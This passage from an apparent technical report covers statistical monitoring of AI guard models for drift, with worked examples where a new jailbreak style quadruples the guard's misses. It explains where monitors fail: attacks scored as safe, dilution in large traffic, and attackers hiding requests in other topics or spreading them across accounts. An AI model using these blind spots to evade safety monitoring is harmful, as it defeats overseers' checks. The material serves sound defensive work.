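Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare the user from guessing a time-scale for change. Their algorithm, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent values and considers ways of splitting it into an older part of $n_0$ values and a newer part of $n_1$. If the two averages differ by more than a bound $\varepsilon$, it drops the oldest data. The version for practical use has

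$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\,\sigma^2 \ln\frac{2}{\delta'}} + \frac{2}{3m}\ln\frac{2}{\delta'}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}, \qquad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{n_0 + n_1}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the whole window and $\delta$ sets how readily the algorithm cuts the window. For example, suppose a window of 1,000 labels has 5% errors in the older half and 20% in the newer half. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.125. The averages differ by 0.15, so the algorithm drops the older half.

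The bound requires many labels when errors are rare. In the audit sample, the share of harmful requests rises by only 0.00076. With a year of stable audits in the window and 1,000 labels a day, the newer part would need about 51,000 labels before the difference exceeded $\varepsilon$, which takes seven weeks. CUSUM is much faster here because the operator supplies the normal rate and the size of a rise worth catching, neither of which ADWIN uses.

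### Tracking risk with a guarantee

All these detectors rerun as labels arrive, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this with an ordinary confidence bound that should fail 10% of the time. It failed at that rate when they computed it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it after every new observation, the chance that it had failed at some point quickly passed 10%.

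Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that hold at all times together with a stated probability. Let $R_S$ be the model's risk (its expected loss) on data from before deployment, and $R_T$ its risk on live data. The procedure computes an upper bound $U_S$ on $R_S$ once and a lower bound $L_t$ on $R_T$ after each label or batch of labels. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

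where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is an increase the operator is willing to tolerate. If the true increase stays within the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most $\delta$, however long the monitoring goes on.

The tolerance matters for guard models because their traffic often changes in ways that don't reduce their accuracy. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was given distorted ones. Moving the digit within the image was the only distortion that consistently reduced accuracy, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. A monitor that checked only whether the images had changed would have raised alarms for the other distortions too.

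The method is weaker when misses are rare because both the baseline and later miss rates are hard to estimate precisely. A baseline month with 8 misses in 30,000 audited requests gives a rate of 0.00027, but the 97.5% upper bound is 0.00053, half the rate after the decline. A cruder bound such as Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for the low variance of rare events, would require about 30 million labels to estimate the rate to within 0.00025.

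The other difficulty is that, when the data keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas's live bound tracks the *running risk*, the average risk since monitoring began. Suppose the operator tolerates a doubling of the miss rate among passed requests, and the rate suddenly quadruples after $T$ normal days. The running risk after $d$ more days is $(T + 4d)/(T + d)$ times the normal rate, which reaches 2 only when $d = T/2$. After 100 normal days, the running risk would therefore take another 50 days to reach the limit, even if every label were known. Podkopaev and Ramdas described a standard solution, which is to start a new test at every time step and raise the alarm when any of the tests does. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with a minimum average time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) also applied a change-detection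 method to a model's loss, with a shorter expected delay for larger rises in loss.

### How many labels, and from where

A rise in misses is much cheaper to detect than the level is to measure. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many labels a platform would need to report how much harmful content its filters leave up. To estimate a share $p$ of harmful items to within 20%, with 95% confidence, random sampling takes

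$$n = \frac{1.96^2}{0.2^2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p} \approx 96\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

That is 1,532 labels for $p = 0.059$ and 95,941 for $p = 0.001$. The example service before the decline would need about 378,000 labels, which is more than a year of audits.

Wei and colleagues called $p$ the false negative rate, but it is the share of *passed* requests that are harmful, while the false negative rate is the share of *harmful* requests that pass. Confusing the two can lead an operator to mistake a rise in harmful traffic for a decline in the guard. If four times as many people send harmful requests and the guard works as well as ever, $p$ also quadruples. An operator can distinguish the two cases by labelling a couple of hundred blocked requests. The harmful share of blocked requests, normally 32%, barely changes in the guard's decline but would rise to about 66% if harmful traffic had quadrupled.

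Most of the labels in a random sample go to obviously harmless text, so operators are tempted to label text the classifier is unsure about instead. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose live traffic to label for an early moderation model. The team combined random samples, high-scoring samples and samples scoring near 0.5. About 40% of the combined selection was harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of a random one. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the combined selection, compared with 0.03% of a random one.

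Labelling only the requests that score just below the cut-off is an excellent way to gather training data but a bad way to watch for drift. Suppose 20,000 of the passed requests each day fall in this band, including 60% of ordinary misses. If all 1,000 labels go to the band, reviewers find 7.5 misses a day, thirty times as many as with random sampling. Then the new jailbreak style arrives, and the classifier misses 800 of these attacks a day, scoring them far below the cut-off. Familiar misses fall from 250 to 200 because, in this example, the new style replaces some familiar attacks. Reviewers now find 6 misses a day, so the audit appears to show a small improvement even though total misses have quadrupled to 1,000.

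Studies in other fields have also found limits to checking only the predictions a model is least sure of. *Detecting Work Zones in SHRP 2 NDS Videos Using Deep Learning* (2018), a study of road footage, noted that the only way to observe confident errors is to inspect all the predictions, which defeats the purpose of selecting uncertain ones. In *Active Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2019), choosing the most uncertain traffic led to perfect detection of a common attack within five queries, but was unreliable for a rare one.

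Stratified sampling gets some of the savings without the blind spot. The operator divides passed requests into bands by score, labels a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the band:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat{p}_h.$$

The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor, as long as every band gets some labels. The most efficient split gives each band labels in proportion to $N_h\sigma_h$, where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the labels within the band. The operator can estimate $\sigma_h$ from a small pilot sample. In tests by Wei and colleagues, stratifying reduced the number of labels needed by up to half on a set of news-site comments and by 15–42% on six Reddit forums.

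In the example, the formula assigns only 15% of the labels to the uncertain band and 85% to the requests that look safe, because there are so many more of them. This split needs 46% fewer labels than random sampling for an equally precise estimate. The bands also allow a better alarm. Labelling 850 safe-looking requests a day finds an average of 0.6 misses a week before the decline and 5.4 after it. An alarm set at four or more misses a week would fire falsely in about 0.4% of weeks and catch the decline in its first week 79% of the time, compared with 1% and 71% for the simple random audit.

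An operator can also give each request its own chance of selection and weight each miss by the inverse of that chance. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) used this method to count rare errors that a plain random subsample would probably have missed entirely. The estimate is unbiased, but it becomes erratic when errors occur in requests that had a low chance of selection. A miss with a tenth of the average chance counts ten times as much as a miss with the average chance, so a single confident miss can change the estimate a lot.

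Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, objected that constant checking wastes labels whenever the model proves stable. The objection applies here, since a year of audits on a healthy guard uses 365,000 labels and finds only about 93 misses.

### Late labels and wrong labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure accepts labels that arrive late and in batches, but if reviewers take five days, each alarm comes five days later. In that time, the example service lets through 3,750 more harmful requests than it normally would. Reviewers may also settle easy cases before ambiguous ones, which would make an early count for the latest week too low. Grouping labels by request date and waiting until each day's batch is complete avoids that bias.

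Wrong labels do more damage. Even if reviewers marked only one acceptable request in a thousand as harmful, they would report seven false misses a week on top of the 1.8 real ones. To keep false alarms at about 1% of weeks, the operator would have to raise the threshold from 6 to 17, and the chance of catching the decline in its first week would fall from 71% to about 25%. Fixing this error takes little work, because a second, more careful reviewer has to check only the nine or so requests a week that the first reviewers marked as harmful.

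The opposite error, marking a harmful request acceptable, is harder to correct because finding it means going through the whole sample again. Markov and colleagues found that overall agreement between annotators and auditors was a poor measure of quality, since nearly all the items were harmless and easy to agree on. For each category of harm, they instead audited ten samples that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model had rated more than 50% likely to be harmful. The second group can reveal harm that annotators overlooked, but only if the model scored it above 50%, so this audit would also miss a jailbreak that both the annotators and the model rated harmless.

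### A stronger model as labeller

A large language model can label far more requests than people can. If its labels simply replace human ones, however, its mistakes become part of the estimate. *Prediction-powered inference* corrects for them with a small human sample. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, built it into Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure. With $N$ machine-labelled items and $n$ items that have both kinds of label, the estimated risk is

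$$\hat{R} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde{\ell}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - \eta\,\tilde{\ell}_i\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss according to the human label and $\tilde{\ell}$ the loss according to the machine label. The second sum estimates the labeller's bias and removes it. The estimate is unbiased for any $\eta$ chosen in advance, so a bad labeller costs precision but does not distort the average.

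The team tested this on a small model answering questions, with one true label and fifteen machine labels at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the running risk passed the permitted level at about step 280. The labels-only monitor raised an alarm at about step 530, and the prediction-powered monitor at about step 500. The quality of the labeller made a larger difference. The average alarm came at step 509 with a three-billion-parameter labeller and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. By default, the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a system that pages staff at night.

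Savings on a guard model depend mainly on how often the labeller flags acceptable text. Suppose it recognises a share $s$ of the misses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the acceptable passed requests. With plentiful machine labels and the best $\eta$, the number of human labels needed for a given precision shrinks to roughly

$$1 - \frac{p s^2}{p s + f}$$

of what it was. For $p = 0.00025$ and $s = 0.9$, a labeller with $f = 0.1\%$ saves only 17% of the human labels. One with $f = 0.01\%$ saves 63%.

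An operator might do better to screen passed requests with the stronger model and have people check what it flags. Screening 100,000 passed requests a day with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1\%$ would send reviewers about 123 requests, of which 23 would be real misses. Reviewers would read an eighth as many requests as in the original audit and find about ninety times as many misses. If the stronger model also detected the new jailbreak style, the number of misses found would jump to 91 a day, and the operator would know almost at once. But if it missed the new style completely, reviewers would find only the familiar misses, and the number would fall to 18. Reviewers therefore also have to label some randomly chosen requests that both models passed.

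## Tests that need no labels

Unlike an audit, a label-free monitor uses only the requests and the guard's scores, which the operator already has, so it can cover all traffic at little cost. However, it detects changes in the traffic, which may or may not make the guard less accurate.

Most label-free monitors use a *two-sample test*. The operator picks a reference window, ideally from a period when audits showed the guard working well, and a detection window of recent requests. The monitor measures the difference between the windows as a single number. It then computes the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if both windows came from the same distribution, and raises an alarm if the p-value falls below a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%. If the monitor compresses the data first, Seldon recommends fitting the compression step on separate data, because otherwise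 it may fit quirks of the reference window and make any new data look different.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs a single number for each request, and the guard's score is an obvious choice. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(s)$ be the share of reference requests that score $s$ or less, and $F_{\text{new}}(s)$ the same share for recent requests. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

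$$D = \max_s |F_{\text{new}}(s) - F_{\text{ref}}(s)|.$$

With $n$ requests in one window and $m$ in the other, the test raises an alarm when

$$D > c(\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}, \qquad c(\alpha) = \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{\alpha}{2}}.$$

At the 5% level, $c$ is about 1.36. Suppose each window holds 1,000 requests, and 95% of the reference requests score below 0.1 but only 88% of the recent ones do. If this is the largest gap between the two distributions, $D = 0.07$. This exceeds the critical value of $1.36\sqrt{2/1000} \approx 0.061$, so the monitor raises an alarm, with a p-value of about 0.015.

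Larger windows make real changes easier to detect, but they do not make false alarms rarer. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) explains that, with more data, the p-value tends to 0 if there is drift but does not tend to 1 if there is none. When there is no drift, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time at any window size.

The reference window can stay fixed or move forward with the traffic. KSWIN (Kolmogorov-Smirnov windowing), which Raab, Heusinger and Schleif introduced in *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020), uses a moving reference window. It keeps the latest 300 data points and, at each step, compares the newest 30 with 30 drawn at random from the other 270. If the data have several features, it tests each one separately.

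These settings suit a guard model badly. At the recommended level of $\alpha = 0.0001$, the paper's formula requires a KS distance above $\sqrt{-\ln(0.0001)/30} \approx 0.55$, so a new kind of request would have to make up more than half of recent traffic before the monitor could be expected to react. The 300-request window is also too short, covering only about 26 seconds for a service with a million requests a day. A jailbreak that spreads over several days barely changes the traffic in that time. By the time it is common, it appears in both parts of the window, a problem that a fixed reference avoids.

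KSWIN's own evaluation is not encouraging either. By Raab and colleagues' counts, it raised an alarm at 5.2% of the time steps with drift and 6.4% of those without. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nearly all the drift steps came from streams that changed at every step, and some other streams drifted continuously but counted as having one drift each. Even so, the figures provide no evidence that alarms coincided with drift. The researchers considered false alarms harmless because their system responded by retraining on recent labelled data, which they expected to help anyway. Retraining a guard model this way would require new labels after every alarm.

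You can't tell from a detector's name whether it needs labels. For example, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a version of KSWIN that compares windows of the model's errors, which can't be identified without labels.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

A score reduces a request to one number and discards most of what might have changed. Embeddings keep much more, but they have hundreds of coordinates. An operator could run a KS test on each coordinate with a Bonferroni correction, which divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests. But these tests miss changes that affect only how the coordinates combine. For example, suppose one coordinate roughly measures whether a request is fiction, and another whether it concerns chemistry. If users start asking for chemistry instructions inside stories, while other stories and other chemistry questions become slightly rarer, the distribution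 of each coordinate can stay the same.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the coordinates together. It uses a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two embeddings are. The usual choice is $k(x,y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. If $x$ and $x'$ are random reference requests and $y$ and $y'$ are random recent ones,

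$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 within each window but 0.29 between them. Then $\text{MMD}^2 = 0.30 + 0.30 - 2 \times 0.29 = 0.02$. If the windows came from the same distribution, the three averages would differ only by chance, and the result would be close to zero.

A *permutation test* shows how large the chance differences are:

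1. Compute $\text{MMD}^2$ for the real windows.
2. Pool all the requests, shuffle them, and split them into two new windows of the original sizes.
3. Compute $\text{MMD}^2$ again, and repeat the shuffle perhaps 1,000 times.
4. Take the share of shuffles that gave a value at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value.

If the kernel width $\sigma$ is too small, almost every pair of requests looks unrelated, and if it is too large, almost every pair looks alike. A common choice is the median distance between pairs of reference requests. The embedding model's training also affects which changes a monitor can detect, as Seldon points out. An embedding that mostly captures topic could place a chemistry jailbreak among ordinary chemistry questions.

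MMD is also expensive, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the window size. Two windows of 10,000 requests have about 200 million pairs. Tan and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2025, borrowing from statistical process control, the practice of monitoring factory output for signs of change. It divides the training data, the reference window and the detection window into $n$ small batches each. For each $i$, it measures the distance from training batch $T_i$ to reference batch $R_i$ and to detection batch $D_i$, and takes the difference:

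$$\Delta_i = \text{dist}(T_i, R_i) - \text{dist}(T_i, D_i).$$

A paired t-test then checks whether the average of the $\Delta_i$ differs from zero. The test requires no shuffling, and the operator can choose any measure of distance.

The team tested this on simulated data with 100 features, giving each method about the same amount of computation. When every feature's average rose by 0.03 standard deviations, batched MMD missed the change in 25% of runs and MMD with a permutation test missed it in 96%. The gap is mostly due to the computation budget, which allowed 10,000 data points per window for batched MMD and 100 for the permutation test. That budget assumed the permutation test would recompute every similarity after each shuffle, but a program can store and reuse them.

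The choice of distance also had a large effect. When only the correlations between features changed, feature-by-feature KS tests missed the drift in 91–99% of runs, even with about 88,000 data points. Comparing batches by Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, missed it in at most 5% of runs. When the averages changed slightly, however, the KS tests detected the drift in every run, while the Kullback-Leibler comparison missed it in over 90%. An operator who does not know what kind of change to expect therefore cannot know which distance to choose. In addition, all the data were Gaussian, and real embeddings may behave differently.

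### A classifier that separates old from new

Another approach is to train a classifier to work out which window a request came from:

1. Label every reference request "old" and every recent request "new". These labels are free, because they depend only on the date.
2. Train a classifier on half of each window.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
4. Raise an alarm if the accuracy is higher than guessing would plausibly achieve. With equal windows and $n$ held-out requests, guessing gives 50% with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$.

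The third step has to use held-out requests. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports a control test on one guard's embeddings, with the data split at random so that there was no drift to find. The classifier still reached 94% accuracy on its training data, but did little better than guessing on held-out data.

One advantage of this method is that, after an alarm, reviewers can read the held-out requests that the classifier most confidently labelled "new" and may recognise the new style from a few dozen.

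The classifier's accuracy also gives a minimum size for the change. The *total variation distance* $d$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of requests. *VX-One* (2026) states that $d = 1 - 2b$, where $b$ is the error rate of the best possible classifier, averaged over the two windows. A real classifier does no better than the best one, so its error rate gives only a lower bound on $d$. On weekly malware data, *VX-One* reports a distance of at least 0.15 to 0.24, which corresponds to error rates of about 43% to 38%. If the classifier cannot separate the windows, the traffic may be the same, or the classifier may be too weak to find the difference.

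### Margin density

Tests on embeddings also respond to harmless changes, such as the start of a school term. Some researchers have tried to reduce these false alarms by monitoring changes near the classifier's decision boundary.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, proposed margin density drift detection, or MD3. It tracks the share of inputs that the classifier is unsure about. For a classifier with probabilities, an input counts as uncertain if the probabilities of the two classes differ by at most 0.5. For a guard with a cut-off of 0.5, that means a score between 0.25 and 0.75. Let $S_t$ be 1 if input $t$ is uncertain and 0 otherwise. The margin density is a moving average,

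$$MD_t = \lambda\,MD_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,S_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{N-1}{N},$$

where a larger $N$ gives a longer memory. MD3 suspects drift when $|MD_t - MD_{\text{ref}}| > \theta\,\sigma_{\text{ref}}$. It estimates the normal level $MD_{\text{ref}}$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ by cross-validation on the training data, and the experiments used $\theta = 2$. After an alarm, the system requests $N$ labels and retrains only if they confirm a loss of accuracy.

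In one experiment, the team shuffled features partway through six ordinary datasets. Shuffling the most informative quarter of the features worsened the classifier's performance, while shuffling the least informative quarter hardly affected it. MD3 detected all six harmful changes and raised one false alarm across both tests. The comparison method, which measures changes in every feature's histogram, also detected all six but raised 18 false alarms.

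The team also used four security datasets with natural drift. The table shows accuracy, with the share of data that needed labels in brackets. The MD3 column is for a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a built-in margin.

| Dataset | Never updated | Monitored with every label | MD3 | Feature histograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57.5% | 90.6% (100%) | 87.3% (18.9%) | 80.7% (18.9%) |
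| SpamAssassin | 67.0% | 92.8% (100%) | 92.8% (12.6%) | 92.6% (21.9%) |
| Phishing | 86.9% | 92.9% (100%) | 91.7% (5.3%) | 92.8% (21.3%) |
| Network intrusion | 79.6% | 90.1% (100%) | 89.4% (7.9%) | 87.2% (15.8%) |

MD3 came within about three points of the fully labelled monitor on every dataset. However, the classifiers in these experiments lost between 6 and 33 points of accuracy without updates, while the example guard loses 0.07 points of overall accuracy when its misses quadruple. The confirmation step would therefore need changing, because the experiments used at most 2,500 labels after an alarm, and a random sample of that size from the guard's passed requests would contain about 0.6 misses before the decline and 2.5 after. The baseline would also need changing, since guard developers often train on far more harmful requests than a live service receives.

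MD3 also depends on the classifier using many features for its decisions, so that a change in some of them creates uncertainty. When the team used a form of logistic regression that relies on few features, MD3 missed the drift in the phishing data completely.

The more serious weakness is that margin density can miss errors the classifier makes with confidence. In one of Sethi and Kantardzic's artificial examples, the data moved across the decision boundary and well beyond it. The error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but margin density changed by no more than 5. They considered such changes rare because all the features have to shift at once. Such changes may be rare in spreadsheet data, but translating a request into classical Chinese changes almost every word in it.

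### STUDD

STUDD, a student-teacher method from Cerqueira and colleagues, monitors whether a student model can still predict the decisions of the deployed classifier, its teacher. The developers run the teacher on its training data, replace the true labels with its predictions, and train the student on the result. In use, both models classify every new input, and a standard detector such as Page-Hinkley tracks how often they disagree. The student learned to imitate the teacher only on familiar data, so disagreement should rise on unfamiliar data.

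The team compared ten methods on 19 data streams. After each alarm, the system retrained the classifier on the latest 500 or 1,000 labelled examples. The table gives average ranks for seven of the methods, where 1 is best.

| Method | Rank for accuracy | Rank for using few labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 7.82 | 2.13 |
| STUDD | 6.97 | 3.50 |
| KS on outputs, moving reference | 6.58 | 4.34 |
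| KS on outputs, fixed reference | 5.79 | 4.76 |
| KS on every feature | 4.50 | 8.58 |
| Page-Hinkley on true errors | 4.34 | 6.24 |
| Retrain at regular intervals | 4.16 | 9.24 |

Among the four label-free detectors, the more labels a method used, the more accurate its classifier was. This suggests that much of the benefit came from retraining often rather than from well-timed alarms. The clearest case is the feature-by-feature KS test, which used as many labels on a bike-rental stream as retraining at regular intervals and got the same accuracy.

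On seven of the 19 streams, STUDD matched the never-retrained model in both accuracy and label use, which suggests that it raised no alarms. Raising none was reasonable on four of these streams, where regular retraining hardly helped or even hurt, but it was a mistake on the other three. The worst case was the bike stream, where the classifier scored 0.02 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), compared with 0.33 under regular retraining.

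When applied to a guard model, STUDD could easily react to the harmful requests the guard catches instead of the ones it misses. The guard passes more than 98% of the example service's traffic, so a student trained on its decisions would probably label most unfamiliar requests "safe". The student would then agree with the guard when the guard misses a new jailbreak and disagree when the guard catches one. In the example, the guard misses 800 of the 1,000 daily requests in the new style, and those 800 might produce no disagreement.

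### Two worlds with the same traffic

Some changes are impossible to detect without labels. Suppose a service has always allowed campaign messages for political candidates but forbids them from 1 March, and users keep sending exactly the requests they would have sent under the old rules. If nobody updates the guard, it becomes less accurate, but its inputs and outputs are the same as if the rules had never changed.

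A label-free monitor uses the requests $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and perhaps some random numbers for shuffling. Scores, embeddings and a student's predictions add nothing that could distinguish the worlds, because a fixed model computes all of them from the requests. The probability of an alarm is therefore the same in both:

$$P_1(\text{alarm}) = P_2(\text{alarm}).$$

Suppose two worlds have the same inputs, but the correct labels change only in the second. A monitor that uses only the inputs is equally likely to raise an alarm in both. Any alarm in the first world is false, so if the operator limits false alarms to 5%, the monitor has at most a 5% chance of detecting the change in the second. Tan and colleagues acknowledged this limit for their own method. Raab and colleagues avoided it by assuming that the inputs always change when the correct labels do.

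Changes in what words mean are harder for operators to deal with than changes to their own rules, which they at least know about. Suppose many users start asking where to buy "blue raisins", which could be a new snack or a nickname for an illegal drug. A monitor might well detect the new phrase, but it would raise the same alarm in either case. Only someone who knew what the phrase meant could tell whether the guard was making mistakes.

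### Jailbreaks that score as safe

Most new jailbreaks do change the text of requests, so the two-worlds argument does not rule out detecting them. But a monitor that uses only scores has a similar blind spot. Let $e$ be the mixing rate and $G$ the distribution of scores for the new style. The new distribution of scores is then

$$F_{\text{new}} = (1-e)\,F_{\text{ref}} + e\,G.$$

If the guard gives the new jailbreaks the same low scores as ordinary harmless requests, $G$ is almost the same as $F_{\text{ref}}$, and so is $F_{\text{new}}$, even if the jailbreaks make up half of all traffic. Leong tested 22 attacks optimised to make one guard label them safe, and a KS monitor on that guard's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

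A score monitor is best at detecting new jailbreak styles that the guard already scores as somewhat harmful, and worst at detecting those it scores as harmless. Margin density has the same weakness because it also depends only on scores. Tests on embeddings can still detect the jailbreaks that score as harmless, because their wording is different.

### Dilution

Even a new style with unusual scores may be too rare to detect. Subtracting $F_{\text{ref}}$ from both sides of the equation above gives

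$$D = e \cdot \max_s |G(s) - F_{\text{ref}}(s)| \le e,$$

so if a share $e$ of the traffic changes, the true KS distance is at most $e$. With two windows of $w$ requests, the critical value at the 5% level is $1.36\sqrt{2/w}$. Setting this equal to $e$ gives the window size at which the test has roughly an even chance of raising an alarm:

$$w = 2\left(\frac{1.36}{e}\right)^2 \approx \frac{3.7}{e^2}.$$

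| Mixing rate | Requests needed in each window |
|---|---|
| 20% | 92 |
| 10% | 370 |
| 1% | 37,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.7 million |
| 0.025% | 59 million |

In the example service, the new style makes up 0.1% of traffic, so each window needs about 3.7 million requests, or nearly four days of traffic. During that time, the guard misses about 750 more harmful requests a day than before. A fixed reference window much larger than the detection window would reduce the wait by up to half. These figures assume the best case, where the new requests score higher than almost everything else, but the guard would probably block many such requests. If the largest gap between $G$ and $F_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.5 instead of 1, the windows have to be four times as large.

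Published tests on guard models use much higher mixing rates. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), each attack campaign grows to 30% of the traffic. Leong found in a simulation that a KS test with a window of 100 needed a mixing rate of about 20% to detect a change reliably. The formula gives a similar figure, 19%, although Leong set the alarm threshold differently.

Other whole-traffic tests have the same problem. MMD is the distance between the average positions of the two windows in a space that the kernel defines. Replacing a share $e$ of the traffic with requests in a new style moves the average by only $e$ times the distance to the new style's average. $\text{MMD}^2$ is therefore $e^2$ times what it would be if all the traffic had changed, or one millionth at a mixing rate of 0.1%. The total variation distance between the windows is at most $e$, so at that rate even the best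 possible classifier would correctly label requests as old or new at most 50.05% of the time. Distinguishing that accuracy from guessing at the 5% level would take about 2.7 million held-out requests.

Margin density is more sensitive if the new requests fall in the uncertain range. If all of them do, along with 2% of ordinary requests, the share of requests in that range rises to about 2.1%. With a precisely known baseline, that increase reaches three standard deviations after about 180,000 requests, or between four and five hours. But an ordinary change in topics could easily move the share by a tenth of a percentage point too.

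A test with a window large enough to detect a change in 0.1% of traffic will also detect a public holiday, a new app that uses the service, or a popular news story. The formula counts only random variation as noise, but at this scale real, harmless changes are likely to be a bigger problem.

The dilution limit applies to tests that average over all traffic. An operator who knew what the new style looked like could find several examples in a few thousand requests. Methods that look for small groups of unusual requests try to get some of this benefit without knowing the style in advance.

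### Choosing a narrower stream

An operator can reduce dilution by monitoring part of the traffic separately. Suppose a stream contains a share $a$ of all requests and a share $c$ of those in the new style. Its mixing rate is

$$e_{\text{stream}} = \frac{c}{a}\,e.$$

The required window shrinks with the square of the mixing rate, but a narrower stream also takes longer to fill a window of any given size. With $N$ requests a day across the whole service, the time needed is

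$$T \approx \frac{3.7}{e^2 N}\cdot\frac{a}{c^2} \text{ days}.$$

Splitting off a stream therefore saves time whenever $a < c^2$. The table applies this to the example service, with invented but plausible shares. The calculation assumes that the monitor uses a number, such as a score or one coordinate of an embedding, that fully separates the new style from other requests in the stream.

| Stream | Share of traffic | Share of new style | Mixing rate | Window | Time |
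|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 3.7 million | 3.7 days |
| One topic, such as chemistry | 2% | 80% | 4% | 2,300 | 2.8 hours |
| One business customer | 0.5% | 50% | 10% | 370 | 1.8 hours |
| Scores just below the cut-off | 2% | 25% | 1.25% | 24,000 | 28 hours |
| All role-play | 30% | 50% | 0.17% | 1.3 million | 4.4 days |

Monitoring chemistry requests separately reduces the time to detect drift from days to hours, but doing the same for role-play increases it, because role-play is nearly a third of the traffic and contains only half of the new requests.

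For very small streams, counting requests may work better than a distribution test. If the service normally receives 500 requests a day in classical Chinese and a jailbreak adds 1,000, the daily volume triples. A count would show this on the first day, whatever scores the guard gave them.

The operator does not know which stream a new attack will appear in, so it has to test many at once. With 200 streams tested at the 5% level, about ten would give a false alarm in every round. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each stream to 0.025%, which raises $c(\alpha)$ from 1.36 to 2.12 and makes the windows 2.4 times as large. The chemistry stream would then take about seven hours, which is still far less than four days.

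Attackers can also affect which stream a request enters. If users hide requests for malware inside fake software manuals, a topic classifier may send them to the large stream of ordinary programming questions, where they are diluted again. Splitting traffic by customer or account avoids this problem because it does not depend on the text, but it helps only when the attack is concentrated in a few accounts. If a thousand users each paste the same jailbreak once, no single account's traffic changes much, and a split by language or topic is more likely to group the requests.

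## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

Splitting traffic into streams makes a rare attack easier to detect but multiplies the number of tests. Most of the tests in the previous section, including the batched one from Tan and colleagues, limit the chance of a false alarm in a single comparison. A monitor repeats that comparison for months, so its operator also needs to know how often it will raise a false alarm.

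### Repeated and parallel tests

Suppose a monitor tests one stream every hour at the 1% level. A week has 168 hours, so the monitor gives an average of 1.7 false alarms a week. With twenty streams, it gives 34. If the tests are independent and each has a false alarm probability $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm in $T$ tests is

$$1 - (1-p)^T,$$

a formula that Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, apply to simple factory control charts. For one stream at the 1% level, the chance is 21% in a day and 82% in a week. Tests on overlapping windows are not independent, but the average number of false alarms stays the same. They just arrive in clusters.

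An operator who wants only one false alarm a quarter across all twenty streams runs $13 \times 168 \times 20 = 43{,}680$ tests in that time, so the level for each test must be about 0.0023%. As with the Bonferroni correction, this reduces sensitivity only modestly. The KS test's windows only have to be about 2.1 times as large to make false alarms 437 times rarer.

### Average run length and detection delay

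The *average run length* (ARL) is the average time a monitor runs before its first false alarm when nothing has changed. For independent hourly tests, each with false-alarm probability $p$, the ARL is $1/p$ hours, or 100 hours at the 1% level. A higher threshold lengthens the ARL but also delays detection.

CUSUM, which adds up evidence over time, shows the trade-off. The software company SAS publishes tables for a CUSUM with an allowance of $k = 0.5$ and normally distributed readings, measured in standard deviations from their usual value. The table below assumes one reading an hour.

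| Threshold $h$ | Hours to a false alarm | Delay, shift of 0.5 | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 27 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 931 | 38 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 51 | 12.4 | 6.8 |

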